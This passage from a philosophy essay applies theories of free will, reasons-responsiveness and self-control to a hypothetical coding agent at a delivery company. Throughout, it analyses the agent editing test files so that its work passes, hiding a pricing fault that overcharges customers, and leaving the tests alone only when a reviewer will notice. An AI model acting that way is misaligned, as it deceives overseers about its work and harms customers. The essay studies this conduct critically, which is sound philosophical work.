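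Frankfurt, who had anticipated the regress, replies that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of her first-order desires. If she wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on her work, this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, and she has no further question to answer about a third-order desire. Watson thinks this reply is either arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to go any higher, or an admission that commitment is what matters. In the latter case, a person could commit herself directly to a course of action, and the levels of desire would be unnecessary.

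The charge of arbitrariness seems too strong, since someone who has checked a sum and no longer doubts the answer has a reason to stop checking. But her confidence explains only why she stops, not why a desire about desires had any authority in the first place, so Watson's objection stands on that point. He also describes deliberation more naturally. People usually ask which action is most worth doing, and only rarely which of their desires should move them. Once someone judges an action best, she will normally also want her desire to do it to prevail, so her second-order volition follows from the judgment.

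One can also ask Watson why a judgment about value should count as the agent's own. He answers that a person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others, and that if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left. This works for her values as a whole but is less convincing for any single judgment, since someone can conclude that a career in medicine would be best and still feel that the conclusion is her parents' and not hers.

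### Bratman's plans and policies

Bratman accepts Watson's objection to a hierarchy of desires but thinks a different kind of hierarchy can avoid it. *Structures of Agency*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that he starts from the role of intentions in planning. An intention settles a question, so the person can stop deliberating and arrange other things around the answer. Someone who plans to earn a law degree no longer keeps asking whether to study law, but she does have to work out which courses to take. A policy is a general plan for a certain kind of situation, and a self-governing policy is one about how much weight to give various considerations in deliberation. For example, a person may have a policy of giving no weight to her desire for revenge. Such a policy is higher-level because it settles in advance what will count as a reason for her on many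 later occasions, and how strong a reason it will be.

Bratman's reply to the regress depends on how plans connect the parts of a life. Philosophers in the tradition of John Locke think that psychological links make someone the same person over time. Their standard example is memory, since someone who remembers a party remembers being there herself. Intentions also refer to oneself, but in the future. In an example from *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman decides how he will answer certain questions at an interview that evening. His decision refers to the intention he will have at the interview, and when he answers the questions, he is following through on that decision. A belief or desire, by contrast, can last all day without referring to itself at earlier or later times. Bratman concludes that because policies help make someone one continuing agent, they have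 the best claim to represent her point of view.

Bratman's account also implies that self-government takes place over time. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and cannot say that either is better. Suppose he decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Bratman thinks the young man may govern himself at each moment, since each choice expresses something he values, but that the switch reduces his self-government over time. Bratman also considers Ulysses, who has himself tied to the mast so that he cannot follow the sirens' song. This is successful self-management, but Bratman denies that it is self-government over time, because Ulysses does not govern himself while the sirens are singing.

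The review points out that the reply to Watson relies on a theory of personal identity that Bratman barely develops. It also raises a puzzle about conflicts between policies and judgments. A mother may believe that the welfare of two other children matters more than that of her own child, and still value her own child's welfare more. Bratman can describe this as a policy of giving her child's welfare extra weight, but it isn't clear why the policy would be rational, given what she believes. De Mello Ribeiro, in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, argues that agents may be autonomous without self-governing policies. This seems right, and policies are probably only one way of having a standpoint. Someone who gives up her holiday to nurse a friend may act entirely as herself without having any policy about friends and holidays.

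### Instructions that outrank other instructions

A language-model agent has several features that could serve as a higher-level attitude. The most visible is a ranking of instructions. Developers train many models to prioritize some instructions over others, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, including whose instructions should take priority when they conflict. These documents are good evidence of what the developers intend, but only tests of a model can show whether its training had the intended effect.

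Suppose the delivery company's standing instructions forbid the coding agent to edit the test file, and the agent refuses when an employee asks it to. The agent has followed the higher-ranking instruction, but that instruction concerns an action, so it corresponds at most to a first-order desire. Its rank makes it stronger, just as the addict's craving is stronger than his wish to abstain. A mail-sorting machine may send express letters ahead of ordinary ones, but this doesn't show that it has a desire about its desires.

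Some instructions do have higher-order content. The company might tell the agent to give accurate prices much more weight than speed when the two conflict. Anyone who adopted this instruction would have one of Bratman's self-governing policies. But at first the policy is only the company's, just as a staff handbook can contain a policy that no employee has adopted. To find out whether the agent has adopted it, the company could delete the instruction after many sessions but keep the agent's saved notes. If the agent still gave accuracy the same weight, and used its notes to apply the policy to new kinds of conflict, the policy would have become part of how it organises its work. If the agent stopped giving accuracy that weight once the instruction was gone, its only lasting tendency would be to follow whatever instruction ranks highest.

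The saved notes are closer to Bratman's plans than the instructions are. Suppose an altered test hid a fault for weeks, and the agent then saved a note to treat the tests as correct unless a customer's contract had changed. In a later session it reads the note and repairs the program accordingly. The note refers to future work, and that work carries out the earlier decision. Without such notes, an agent might repair the program on Monday and edit the tests on Tuesday in the same circumstances, like Sartre's young man changing his mind. An agent that locked the test file at the end of each session would be managing its later behaviour as Ulysses did.

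However, an employee could write a note in the same format, and it might have the same effect. Bratman's theory requires the agent to treat the earlier decision as its own. If the agent treats a note the same way whether it came from its own earlier session or from somebody else, it seems to be following written advice rather than carrying out a plan.

### Values trained into the model

Values could also lie in the model's parameters, where they would persist between sessions without notes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) investigates whether language models merely repeat opinions from their training text or have value systems that shape their decisions. It tests whether a consistent utility function can describe models' choices across many scenarios. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the preferred outcome in any pair has the higher number.

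No such function exists if the preferences are circular, for example if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices between each pair of three outcomes can produce eight patterns, two of which are circular. The absence of a circle in a single group of three is therefore weak evidence of consistent preferences, because random choices would pass the test three times out of four. Larger sets are more informative. Ten outcomes contain 120 groups of three, and random choices would make 30 of them circular on average.

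The paper also considers whether models' utilities have the expected utility property, which concerns choices involving risk. For example, a gamble with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or an outcome worth 0 should be worth 5 to the chooser, so she should prefer it to a certain outcome worth 4.

According to *Utility Engineering*, models' preferences appear to become more coherent as the models become more capable. This counts against the view that models' stated preferences are just an inconsistent mix of what different people have written. It doesn't yet show that the preferences are stable. A model could rank outcomes consistently under one wording or assigned role, and rank them differently but just as consistently under another. A question that allows only two answers can also make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. To test for stability, researchers would need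 to reverse the order of the options, offer "equally good" as an answer, rephrase the scenarios and repeat them in the middle of long tasks. They would also need to compare the answers with what the same model does when it has tools, since a model that says honest records matter may still not trace a rounding error through several files.

Even a perfectly stable utility function would not be a higher-order attitude in Frankfurt's sense. A wanton could rank every outcome without contradiction and still have no preference about which of his desires moves him. Watson's account faces a related difficulty. If a researcher inferred the addicts' utilities from their behaviour, taking the drug would rank highest for both the willing and the unwilling addict. Utilities that fit a person's actions describe her motivational system. To learn whether she acts on her values, the researcher needs separate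 evidence of what she judges worth doing.

The company could gather this evidence about a language-model agent by asking it, in sessions with no task to complete, what an agent should do when it can't both keep prices accurate and pass the tests. The answers would roughly correspond to what Watson's person says in a calm and honest moment, and the company could compare them with how the agent acts near a deadline. A mismatch would suggest either that the answers did not express the agent's values or that something else had overridden those values.

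Watson's divorce example suggests another test. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the agent firmly reluctant to edit test files, and the company then shows it new contracts that make the old prices wrong. An agent that valued accurate prices would update the tests. If it agreed that the tests were now wrong but still refused to change them, its reluctance would resemble the woman's aversion to divorce. It would be a strong first-order tendency, even if the agent described it as a moral principle. *Utility Engineering* concludes that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

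### Criticism and revision of a draft

An agent can also write a plan, criticise it and revise it before acting. The coding agent might propose replacing the two prices in the test file, note that this would hide the fault from the company, and decide to repair the program instead. This looks more like human reflection than a ranking of instructions does.

Whether an agent's criticism of its own plan is higher-order reflection depends partly on what the agent criticises. A comment that the plan would hide a fault is about an action. Frankfurt's theory requires an attitude towards the motive behind the plan, such as rejecting the tendency to do whatever makes the tests pass soonest. On Watson's view, deliberation is mostly about actions, so the criticism could express a value even if it is only about an action, as long as it came from the agent's overall judgment about what was worth doing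 and that judgment determined the revision.

Charles Taylor (1976), in *Responsibility for Self*, distinguishes weak from strong evaluation of one's own desires. In weak evaluation, a person weighs her desires only by convenience or overall satisfaction. She might put off lunch so that she can both swim and eat. In strong evaluation, she judges some desires to be unworthy in themselves, as when she refuses to do something because it would be cowardly. An agent that criticises editing the tests because it would cause more work later is making a weak evaluation. Calling the edit deceitful is strong evaluation if the agent means it, but the word alone is little evidence that it does, because the training text contains many examples of people condemning deceit.

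The regress also arises here. The same model writes both the draft and the criticism, and it isn't obvious why the second text should represent the agent better than the first. The surrounding program could prompt the model to criticize the criticism, and so on. It typically stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the model produces a certain phrase. A fixed limit of, say, three rounds is the kind of arbitrary cut-off that Frankfurt wanted to avoid.

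His idea of a decisive commitment suggests a better criterion, which is whether the verdict survives further questioning. If the agent rejected the edit in the first round and kept rejecting it in the next twenty, more rounds would have little point. But the input to later rounds includes the earlier verdicts, so the model may just be staying consistent with them. A fairer test would give the model the same draft in many new sessions, with arguments on both sides and no earlier verdicts. The company would also have to check that the criticism affects the action. Okcu and colleagues found that an agent's choice of move was usually settled before its written reasoning announced one, so a criticism may sometimes come after the choice it seems to produce. If the agent regularly criticises a plan and then carries it out anyway, it has a problem with self-control.

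### Applying the wanton test to the coding agent

A successful repair does not show that the coding agent is more than what Frankfurt calls a wanton. The agent read files, traced an error and selected one of two ways to pass the tests, and a wanton can do all of this. To be more than a wanton, the agent would need a preference about which of its own tendencies moves it to act.

Frankfurt's willing addict would act to restore his craving if it faded, which suggests a way to test for such a preference. Suppose that training has given the coding agent both a tendency to take shortcuts and a tendency to trace faults to their source. The company now lets it choose between a setting that strengthens the tendency to take shortcuts in future sessions and one that weakens it. Consider three agents that have edited the tests equally often. The first chooses the setting that weakens the tendency, and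 chooses it again whenever engineers reverse it. This agent resembles the unwilling addict, although it has a way out that he lacks. The second keeps choosing the setting that strengthens the tendency, as the willing addict would. The third chooses whichever setting is listed first, and as far as this test can show, it is a wanton.

Choosing a setting is itself an action, and the agent might just have a habit of selecting anything labelled "careful". The company could guard against this by giving the settings neutral names and letting the agent learn their effects from records of earlier sessions. The agent might also choose fewer shortcuts only because it wants the prices to be correct. That choice could still reflect a second-order volition, since Frankfurt does not restrict the reasons for having one, but it would support Watson's view that such volitions follow from judgments about what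 is worth doing.

Apologies are much weaker evidence. An agent that edits the tests and then writes that it should not have done so may look like the unwilling addict, but a wanton could produce the same words, because models learn from text in which people constantly apologise. The apology would be stronger evidence if the agent also acted against the tendency, for example by asking the company to check its next change to the test file.

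The coding agent as described has done nothing of this kind, so Frankfurt's account gives no reason to think it has free will. Watson's account is easier to satisfy, because the agent would need only to form overall judgments about what is worth doing and act on them. Bratman's account would require policies that the agent keeps and treats as its own from one session to the next.

An agent could meet any of these requirements and still have terrible values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, coherentists do not require a person's higher-order attitudes to be especially rational or well informed. A coding agent might want to have its tendency to take shortcuts, judge that only passing tests matters, and keep a policy of giving no weight to customers' complaints. It would then edit the price file without any inner conflict, and no evidence that customers were overcharged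 would change what it did.

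## Responding to reasons

An agent with no inner conflict can still ignore every reason to act differently. Reasons-responsive theories of free will treat this as the most important defect. The best known is Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. It requires that the agent own the mechanism that produces the action and that the mechanism be moderately responsive to reasons. Whether it is depends on what the agent would do, acting from the same mechanism, if her reasons were different.

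### The mechanism behind an action

The simpler requirement that the agent herself respond to reasons seems to rule out some free actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the musician Frank Zappa is playing the banjo of his own free will. If Jimi Hendrix came in and asked him to play electric guitar instead, Zappa would gladly switch. But suppose that Jerry Garcia wants to hear the banjo and will secretly manipulate Zappa into continuing if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa would now keep playing the banjo whatever Hendrix asked, so he no longer responds to reasons. Yet Garcia, like Black in Frankfurt's case, never intervenes, and Zappa seems to play as freely as before.

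Fischer therefore looks at the mechanism, whatever part of Zappa's psychology actually produced his playing. To find out whether it responds to reasons, we keep it the same, remove Garcia from the story and ask what Zappa would have done if Hendrix had made his request. This imagined situation was not an option for Zappa. Fischer (2006) explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that such situations matter only because they help specify a property of what actually happened. Similarly, a glass that stays on its shelf is fragile because of what would happen if it fell.

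Fischer's method works better than List's when the coding agent goes straight to the repair but a locked test file would have forced one anyway. We unlock the file, leave the agent unchanged, and tell it that customers have signed new contracts that make the old prices wrong. If it would then update the tests, the actual repair came from a mechanism that responds to reasons.

Carolina Sartorio thinks compatibilists can do without mechanisms. On her view, the absence of a request from Hendrix is one of the causes of Zappa's playing, so the actual history already includes Zappa's sensitivity to that reason. Her proposal avoids the question of where a mechanism begins and ends, but only for those who accept that an absence can be a cause.

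### Between strong and weak responsiveness

Responding to a reason takes two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise that a fact counts for or against an action. Reactivity is the ability to turn that recognition into a choice and then into behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* illustrates the difference with Matilda, who is enjoying a dance so much that she would not stop waltzing even if she heard that her mother was badly hurt and needed her. If she admitted that she ought to stop but kept dancing, she would be receptive to the reason without reacting to it.

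Fischer's earlier work considered a strong and a weak standard for these abilities. Strong responsiveness requires that the same mechanism would lead the agent to recognise and act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise whenever there was one. Anyone who knowingly does wrong fails this standard, because she recognised such a reason and did not act on it. If control required strong responsiveness, nobody could be responsible for knowingly doing wrong, which is the clearest case for blame.

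Weak responsiveness requires only one possible scenario in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. People whose responses make no sense can meet this requirement. Michael McKenna, in *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions* (2005), imagines a woman named Edwina whose treatment of a man in need would change only if he wore a Yankees cap, had just sung a Beatles song or smelled of garlic. Adding more conditions like these would leave the pattern just as perverse.

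Fischer and Ravizza's middle standard is moderate responsiveness. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out its two parts:

1. Regular receptivity: there are possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise. These scenarios form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
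2. Weak reactivity: in at least one possible scenario with the same kind of mechanism, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. The reason need not be moral.

Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. She would recognise a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. She is receptive to a reason, but the pattern is baffling. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a sane and reasonable interviewer asking her about it afterwards. If she could give an explanation that made sense of her answers, the pattern would count as understandable. The pattern need not be perfect, since everyone makes some mistakes.

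They require less reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, they argue, it can react to all of them. Matilda needs money and would stop dancing for $1,000 or more, so she can stop. On this view, her failure to stop for her mother comes from what she cares about, not from an inability.

### Twelve versions of one task

Suppose the delivery company gives the coding agent twelve versions of its task. In each version the test file is open, editing it is the quickest way to make the tests pass, and there is a sufficient reason to leave it alone. Suppose also that the company can reliably tell whether the agent recognises the reason.

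| Versions | Reason to leave the tests alone | Agent recognises it | Agent acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | A reviewer will notice the edit and cancel the job | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 5 to 11 | Customers will pay more than they agreed to | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 12 | Drivers, whose pay depends on the prices, will lose wages | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The agent recognises the reason in eleven versions and acts on it in four. It is not strongly responsive, because it edits the tests in eight versions despite having a sufficient reason not to.

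The agent can still pass the moderate standard. In version 5, for example, it edits the tests and a customer pays too much. It is regularly receptive, since it recognises both the risk of cancellation and the harm to customers, and the latter is a moral reason. It is weakly reactive, since it leaves the tests alone when a reviewer will check them. Acting on the reason in one version would have been enough, even a thirteenth version that the company never tried, because the standard concerns what the mechanism can do and the scores are only evidence of that. If the mechanism is the agent's own and is the same in every version, the agent has guidance control of the edit in version 5.

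Critics find this too lenient, because the agent has never left the tests alone for a customer's sake. If only the risk of detection can change what it does, its edit in version 5 may result from a limitation. A defender can reply that most people would readily blame a clerk who overcharges customers whenever no auditor is due, though he too responds only to the risk of detection. But we blame the clerk because we assume that he could have held back for the customers' sake and did not care to. The coding agent's four successes with a reviewer don't support the same assumption about it unless an agent that can react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason.

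Fischer and Ravizza's own example of an addict casts doubt on the claim that reactivity is all of a piece. Brown is addicted to a very pleasant drug called Plezu, and would turn it down only if an especially strong reason gave him much more energy or focus than usual. His mechanism apparently reacts to strong reasons but not to weaker ones. Fischer and Ravizza reply that the extra energy means a different mechanism is at work. According to the Supplement, McKenna sees no basis for this reply, since one could equally say that a single mechanism reacts only to reasons above a certain strength. In a related case from Alfred Mele, a medical condition makes a man named Fred miss his daughter's wedding. Fischer has admitted that Fred's case is troubling, and according to Todd and Tognazzini he has also argued that the core of the theory would survive without the claim about reactivity.

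The obvious repair is to require more reactivity, though still less than receptivity. McKenna suggests requiring just enough to defeat the objections, but he repeats Mele's warning that specifying how much would be "a tall order". *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza’s View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* discusses an alternative from Coates and Swenson, who treat responsiveness as a matter of degree. For the coding agent, a minimum number of successes would be a poor measure of degree, because the company could raise the score by adding versions with a reviewer. A better measure would be how many kinds of reason the agent can act on, and whether any of them are moral. The coding agent would do badly on this measure, while the clerk might do well if he deals honestly with his friends.

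### Blind spots and ignored reasons

Version 12 raises a different problem, because there the agent does not recognise the reason at all. In Todd and Tognazzini's counterexample, a man named Tony recognises that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them. Inexplicably, he cannot recognise one particular person's pain as a reason, and he slaps that person to amuse a friend. Tony is receptive to a wide range of reasons and sometimes acts on them, so he seems to meet the moderate standard. But it hardly seems fair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise.

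Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such a strange blind spot makes the whole pattern unintelligible. But then Tony's mechanism would not be regularly receptive, and he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he sees that her pain is a reason not to. So the theory gives the wrong verdict about one of the two slaps.

Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. Fischer and Ravizza could claim that receptivity, too, is all of a piece, but then nobody could have a blind spot. A more modest claim, which has some appeal, is that someone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. If a friend sees that he should have kept his promise to Jim, we would not believe him if he said he couldn't see the point of keeping one to Jill. However, Tony could be blind to a whole type of reason, such as reasons that concern pain, and the problem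 would return.

They therefore prefer to add a condition, receptivity to the actual reason, which requires a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present and the agent recognises it. Tony fails this condition when he slaps the person whose pain he can't take into account, and meets it when he slaps Jessica. For the coding agent, the condition distinguishes two explanations of version 12. The agent may have missed the drivers' wages because they appeared near the end of a long document, in which case it might notice them if they were on the first page. Or it may never treat a loss to drivers as a reason, however prominently the company displays it. The agent lacks control of the edit on this ground only in the second case.

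In *Critical Notice of Responsibility and Control* (2002), Paul Russell finds the arguments for both halves of guidance control unpersuasive. The Supplement credits him and McKenna with a parallel objection about reactivity. When someone knowingly does wrong, we blame her for ignoring a particular reason, that the act was wrong. If determinism is true, then in the nearest possible scenario with that same reason, she ignores it again. Her reactivity shows only in her responses to other reasons. Similarly, our grounds for blaming the coding agent for overcharging customers would be what it does when a reviewer is watching.

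The Supplement calls this result ironic and asks whether it is a reason to reject the theory. The result would be harmless if reacting to any one reason showed that an agent could react to every other, including the one it ignored. Without that claim, the objection is serious. McKenna's own remedy resembles one of Ishtiyaque Haji's, which keeps the reason the same and varies the agent's background beliefs. In version 5, the company could keep the overcharge and tell the agent that the deadline is a week away instead of an hour. If the agent then left the tests alone for the customer's sake, it would have reacted to the reason it ignored before. Determinism does not rule this out, because the circumstances are different.

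Russell also doubts that recognising moral reasons is purely intellectual. According to *The Limits of Free Will*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that someone without moral sentiments, such as the feelings involved in holding people responsible, has an impaired grasp of moral reasons and applies them badly. If he is right, the agent's seven correct judgments about customers may overstate its receptivity. But the impairment should then appear in some of its judgments, for instance about unfamiliar cases, and testers could look for it there.

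### What to hold fixed in a machine

All these tests change the reasons while keeping the mechanism the same, so they depend on knowing when a mechanism is the same. The Supplement points out that Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way of deciding this and rely on examples and intuition. Haji specifies what to hold fixed: the desire that leads directly to the action, the motives that give that desire its strength, and the agent's scheme of evaluation.

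In a language-model agent, the narrowest candidate for the mechanism is the computation that produces a single reply. That computation ends with the reply, and different reasons in the input would have produced a different computation. If the mechanism is this narrow, the same mechanism can never operate on different reasons, so no machine could be responsive to reasons.

Another candidate is the model, meaning its parameters. Everything else, including the company's standing instructions, would then be part of the circumstances. This makes responsiveness too easy to show, because almost any capable model would leave the tests alone under some set of instructions. Many companies may also build agents on the same model, so a hospital's agent that left its test files alone would count as evidence that the delivery company's agent had control of its edit.

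The mechanism could also be the model together with its instructions, saved notes and tools. Testers would then change only the facts that the agent finds while it works. This is closest to how we judge the clerk, whose character and commitments we keep the same while we imagine him in other situations. It also fits Fischer's idea that the mechanism is whatever actually produced the action, since the instructions helped produce the edit.

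But an instruction can also be a reason. When a manager tells the clerk to overcharge customers, we regard the order as something for him to weigh, not as part of his psychology. Haji's proposal suggests how to make this distinction for a machine. An instruction to give accurate prices more weight than speed works like part of a scheme of evaluation, so testers should leave it in place. A message that a contract has changed supplies a fact, so they should vary it. Some sentences do both. The statement that the tests record prices agreed with customers gives a fact about the file and also indicates what the company wants the agent to protect.

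Testers need to choose a boundary before they see the results. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a failure by saying that a different mechanism had taken over, as Fischer and Ravizza do with Brown. Testers should also specify the settings. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, counts the model version, the form of the request and the date as parts of the system under test, and treats one model with different amounts of reasoning as several configurations.

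### Dilemmas, wording and written reasons

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) made an early attempt to test whether language models respond to reasons. Porter gave four models (ChatGPT-4, o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus) a dilemma about a self-driving car that must kill either two pedestrians or its one passenger. The models scored each outcome from −100 to +100 and chose one. All four sacrificed the passenger, but when Porter told them that the passenger was their mother, all four sacrificed the pedestrians instead. Porter then raised the number of pedestrians until each model changed its choice, and repeated this with friends pleading with the model.

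| Model | Pedestrians needed to outweigh the mother | With friends pleading |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20 | 500 |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 |

Porter concludes that the models showed reasons-responsiveness and other features of compatibilist free will. The effect of adding pedestrians bears on receptivity, because more deaths are a stronger reason and the choices changed in the right direction. The effect of the friends is harder to interpret. Porter would have counted unchanging decisions as evidence against responsiveness, and treats adjustments to social pressure as evidence for it. But an agent receptive to reasons should also keep its decisions the same when nothing relevant has changed. If pleading is only pressure, Claude Sonnet 3.5's jump from 20 to 500 is evidence against its receptivity.

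The scores are also an unreliable measure of the models' values. Some fall outside the scale, at −105 and −175. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored the option that killed its mother at −90, then −20, and finally +10. In the last stage, Porter asked the models to look for inconsistencies in their decisions and describe any cognitive dissonance (discomfort at such inconsistencies). All four reported inconsistencies, and Porter infers that they experienced dissonance. Since the prompt asked for these reports, they are little evidence of either receptivity or reactivity. The models only answered questions, so the study doesn't test whether they would act on the reasons they gave.

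A better test of receptivity includes changes that should make no difference. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) made such changes in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the first of their four studies gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to 285 people and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. This did not happen with people. In a summary of the research, Cheung and colleagues say that GPT-4o did not share the tendency to answer "no".

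A preference for inaction does not by itself show poor receptivity, since many thoughtful people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The tendency to say "no" is stronger evidence of poor receptivity, because whether a judgment is expressed with "yes" or "no" is not a reason for it. A model that rejects an act under one wording and accepts it under an equivalent one resembles the concert-goer who balks at $5 million but not at $6 million. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers.

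The last of Cheung and colleagues' studies suggests that the biases come from fine-tuning a model as a chatbot. A version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned this way had both biases, but the version without fine-tuning and a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not. Even fine-tuning meant to make a model behave well can evidently make its moral answers less consistent.

Huang tested ten newer models on twenty dilemmas, separating each model's judgment from its habits of answering. Suppose a model endorses an act 90% of the time when "yes" means endorsing it, and 50% of the time when "no" does. Huang measures the model's stance by adding the two proportions and subtracting 1, which gives 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Subtracting the second proportion from the first gives the model's bias toward the word "yes", which is also 0.4. Huang also varied the order and labels of the answers,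 which let Huang distinguish several kinds of bias.

Every configuration had at least one bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a combined pull of −0.91, of which −0.70 was towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked nearly unbiased in the usual check, at −0.08, but it had a pull of 0.42 towards giving an affirmative verdict, whatever labels the answers had. Asking for reasoning changed these biases but did not generally remove them.

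However, when Huang had the models rate the options on a scale, their stances were fairly consistent across equivalent questions. Decisions written in free text largely agreed with the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. So a model may have a stable judgment that a yes-or-no question distorts, and the earlier results may make models look less receptive than they are. But stability is only part of receptivity. Huang never changed the stories, so a model that would give the same verdict whatever the facts would still look stable.

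Reactivity requires the agent to do otherwise because of the reason it recognised, so a suitable change in behaviour is not enough. The agent's written reasoning helps to settle whether this happened only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. Suppose that in versions 1 to 4 the coding agent writes that it will leave the tests alone out of fairness to customers. This is hard to believe given versions 5 to 11, where unfairness to customers never stops it when there is no reviewer. The company could check by removing the reviewer from version 1 and changing nothing else. If the agent then edited the tests, the reviewer had made the difference, even if the reasoning never mentioned one. Porter's study includes no check of this kind on the models' explanations.

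In the grid experiments by Okcu and colleagues, written reasoning affected the agent's moves, but such reasoning can affect a choice and still omit a more important influence. The agent's announcements of a choice are no better a guide to why it chose, since they usually came after its preference had settled. Keshet goes further and holds that language models never respond to reasons as reasons, but no test of behaviour could decide whether this is true.

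Three times, the grid agent moved into a wall it had correctly described, which resembles receptivity without reactivity. But three moves by one model are weak evidence of how common the problem is, and a wall is not a moral reason. Answers to dilemmas could not have revealed this gap between recognizing a reason and acting on it. If the delivery company described its twelve versions to the coding agent and asked what it should do, the agent might answer correctly in eleven and still edit the tests in eight once it had access to the files.

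## Control over impulses

An agent that says it should not edit the tests and then edits them resembles a person with a weak will. This weakness, called akrasia, is acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgment. Self-control is the ability that would have prevented it. Freedman (2017) describes akrasia as a failure of control in which some control remains. Someone who eats a large piece of cheesecake, knowing that she ought not to, still chooses to eat it.

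### Three smokers

Suppose three women each smoke a cigarette at a party. The first has never learned that smoking is harmful, so she is not acting against her own judgment. Only the second is akratic. She judges that she should not smoke, but gives in even though she could refuse. The third makes the same judgment, but like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, she would have smoked whatever she judged.

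The second and third smokers are hard to tell apart from the outside. One test is to change their reasons for not smoking, but even if the second smoker would have put her cigarette away for the host's baby, she may not have been able to refuse it for the sake of her own health. In *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977), Watson doubts that the ability to resist is what distinguishes weakness from compulsion. On his account, an ordinary level of self-control would have been enough to resist the weak person's desire, but not a compulsive one.

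Watson's standard is hard to apply to language-model agents because nobody has settled how much self-control they should have. Changing the reasons to see whether behavior changes works better with these agents than with people, because an experimenter can reset the agent to the same starting point and run the task again.

Aristotle thought that the akratic person has knowledge without using it, like someone who is asleep, mad or drunk. If he is right, some akrasia is close to ignorance. The second smoker knows that smoking is harmful, but she does not use that knowledge when she lights up.

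### Following a judgment and keeping a resolution

Most philosophers tie self-control to judgments of value, according to *Value-deflationist self-control* (Koi, 2026). Alfred Mele, for example, describes it as acting in line with one's better judgment, all things considered. The agent ranks her options, intends to take the one she ranks highest, and keeps to that intention despite a contrary desire.

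Richard Holton ties control over impulses to resolutions, which are intentions that people form in order to withstand temptations they expect. He calls the faculty for keeping resolutions willpower, and he thinks a person shows weakness of will when she gives up a resolution too easily.

The same person can count as weak-willed on one account but not on the other. Suppose a smoker resolves to quit, but at a party two days later she persuades herself that one cigarette would be best after all, and smokes it. She is not akratic, because she acts on the judgment she now holds, but Holton would probably call her weak-willed. Her brother has thought for years that he ought to quit but has never resolved to, so he acts against his better judgment with every cigarette without breaking a resolution.

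Mele describes a case that is difficult for his own account. A youth named Bruce judges that he should not join his friends in breaking into a house, but he goes along with them. During the break-in he is frightened and needs self-control to keep from running away. Mele calls this errant self-control. Koi argues that it is common, and gives the example of Jenny, an injured athlete who thinks it would be best to retire but keeps up her painful training and strict diet. People also use self-control when they don't rank one option above another. Andy thinks the dishes and the laundry are equally worth doing and decides on the dishes. On the way to the kitchen he thinks of the laundry, and he has to coax himself to stick to the dishes.

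Koi therefore defines self-control as whatever an agent does to align her behaviour with her intention despite a competing motivation. Mele prefers to describe the difficult cases in terms of a second ranking. Bruce ranks staying out of the house above breaking in, but he may also rank showing fortitude above running away, and his self-control serves that second ranking. Koi replies that anyone with enough imagination could redescribe any case this way. A dieter who refuses cake might value its flavour more than a diet she follows only because of social pressure, and then her refusal would be errant too.

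Koi is probably right that Bruce uses the same ability as someone who resists a temptation. But Bruce's self-control helps him do what he judges he should not do, so it takes him further from being guided by his own values. Guided control therefore needs both the ability that Koi describes and the use of it that Mele describes.

Both accounts apply to long tasks. Suppose the coding agent writes in its plan that it will not change the test file, and an hour later, with two tests still failing, it changes the file. We would apply Mele's account by looking at what the agent judged best at that moment. We would apply Holton's by looking for something that justified reconsidering the plan, such as a new customer contract. A fault that is hard to fix would not justify it if difficulties of that kind were the reason for making the plan.

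### How people resist

If people always do what they most want to do at the time, it is puzzling how anyone could resist a craving stronger than her resolve. Part of the answer is that she can change how strongly the craving pulls on her. *The skill of self-control* (Bermúdez 2021) gives the example of Tom, who is saving for a house and sees a rare Burgundy on sale. He imagines opening the door of his new home, which doesn't help. He turns to his shopping list, but he is still surrounded by wine. Finally he calls his husband, who tells him to leave the bottle and get on with the shopping.

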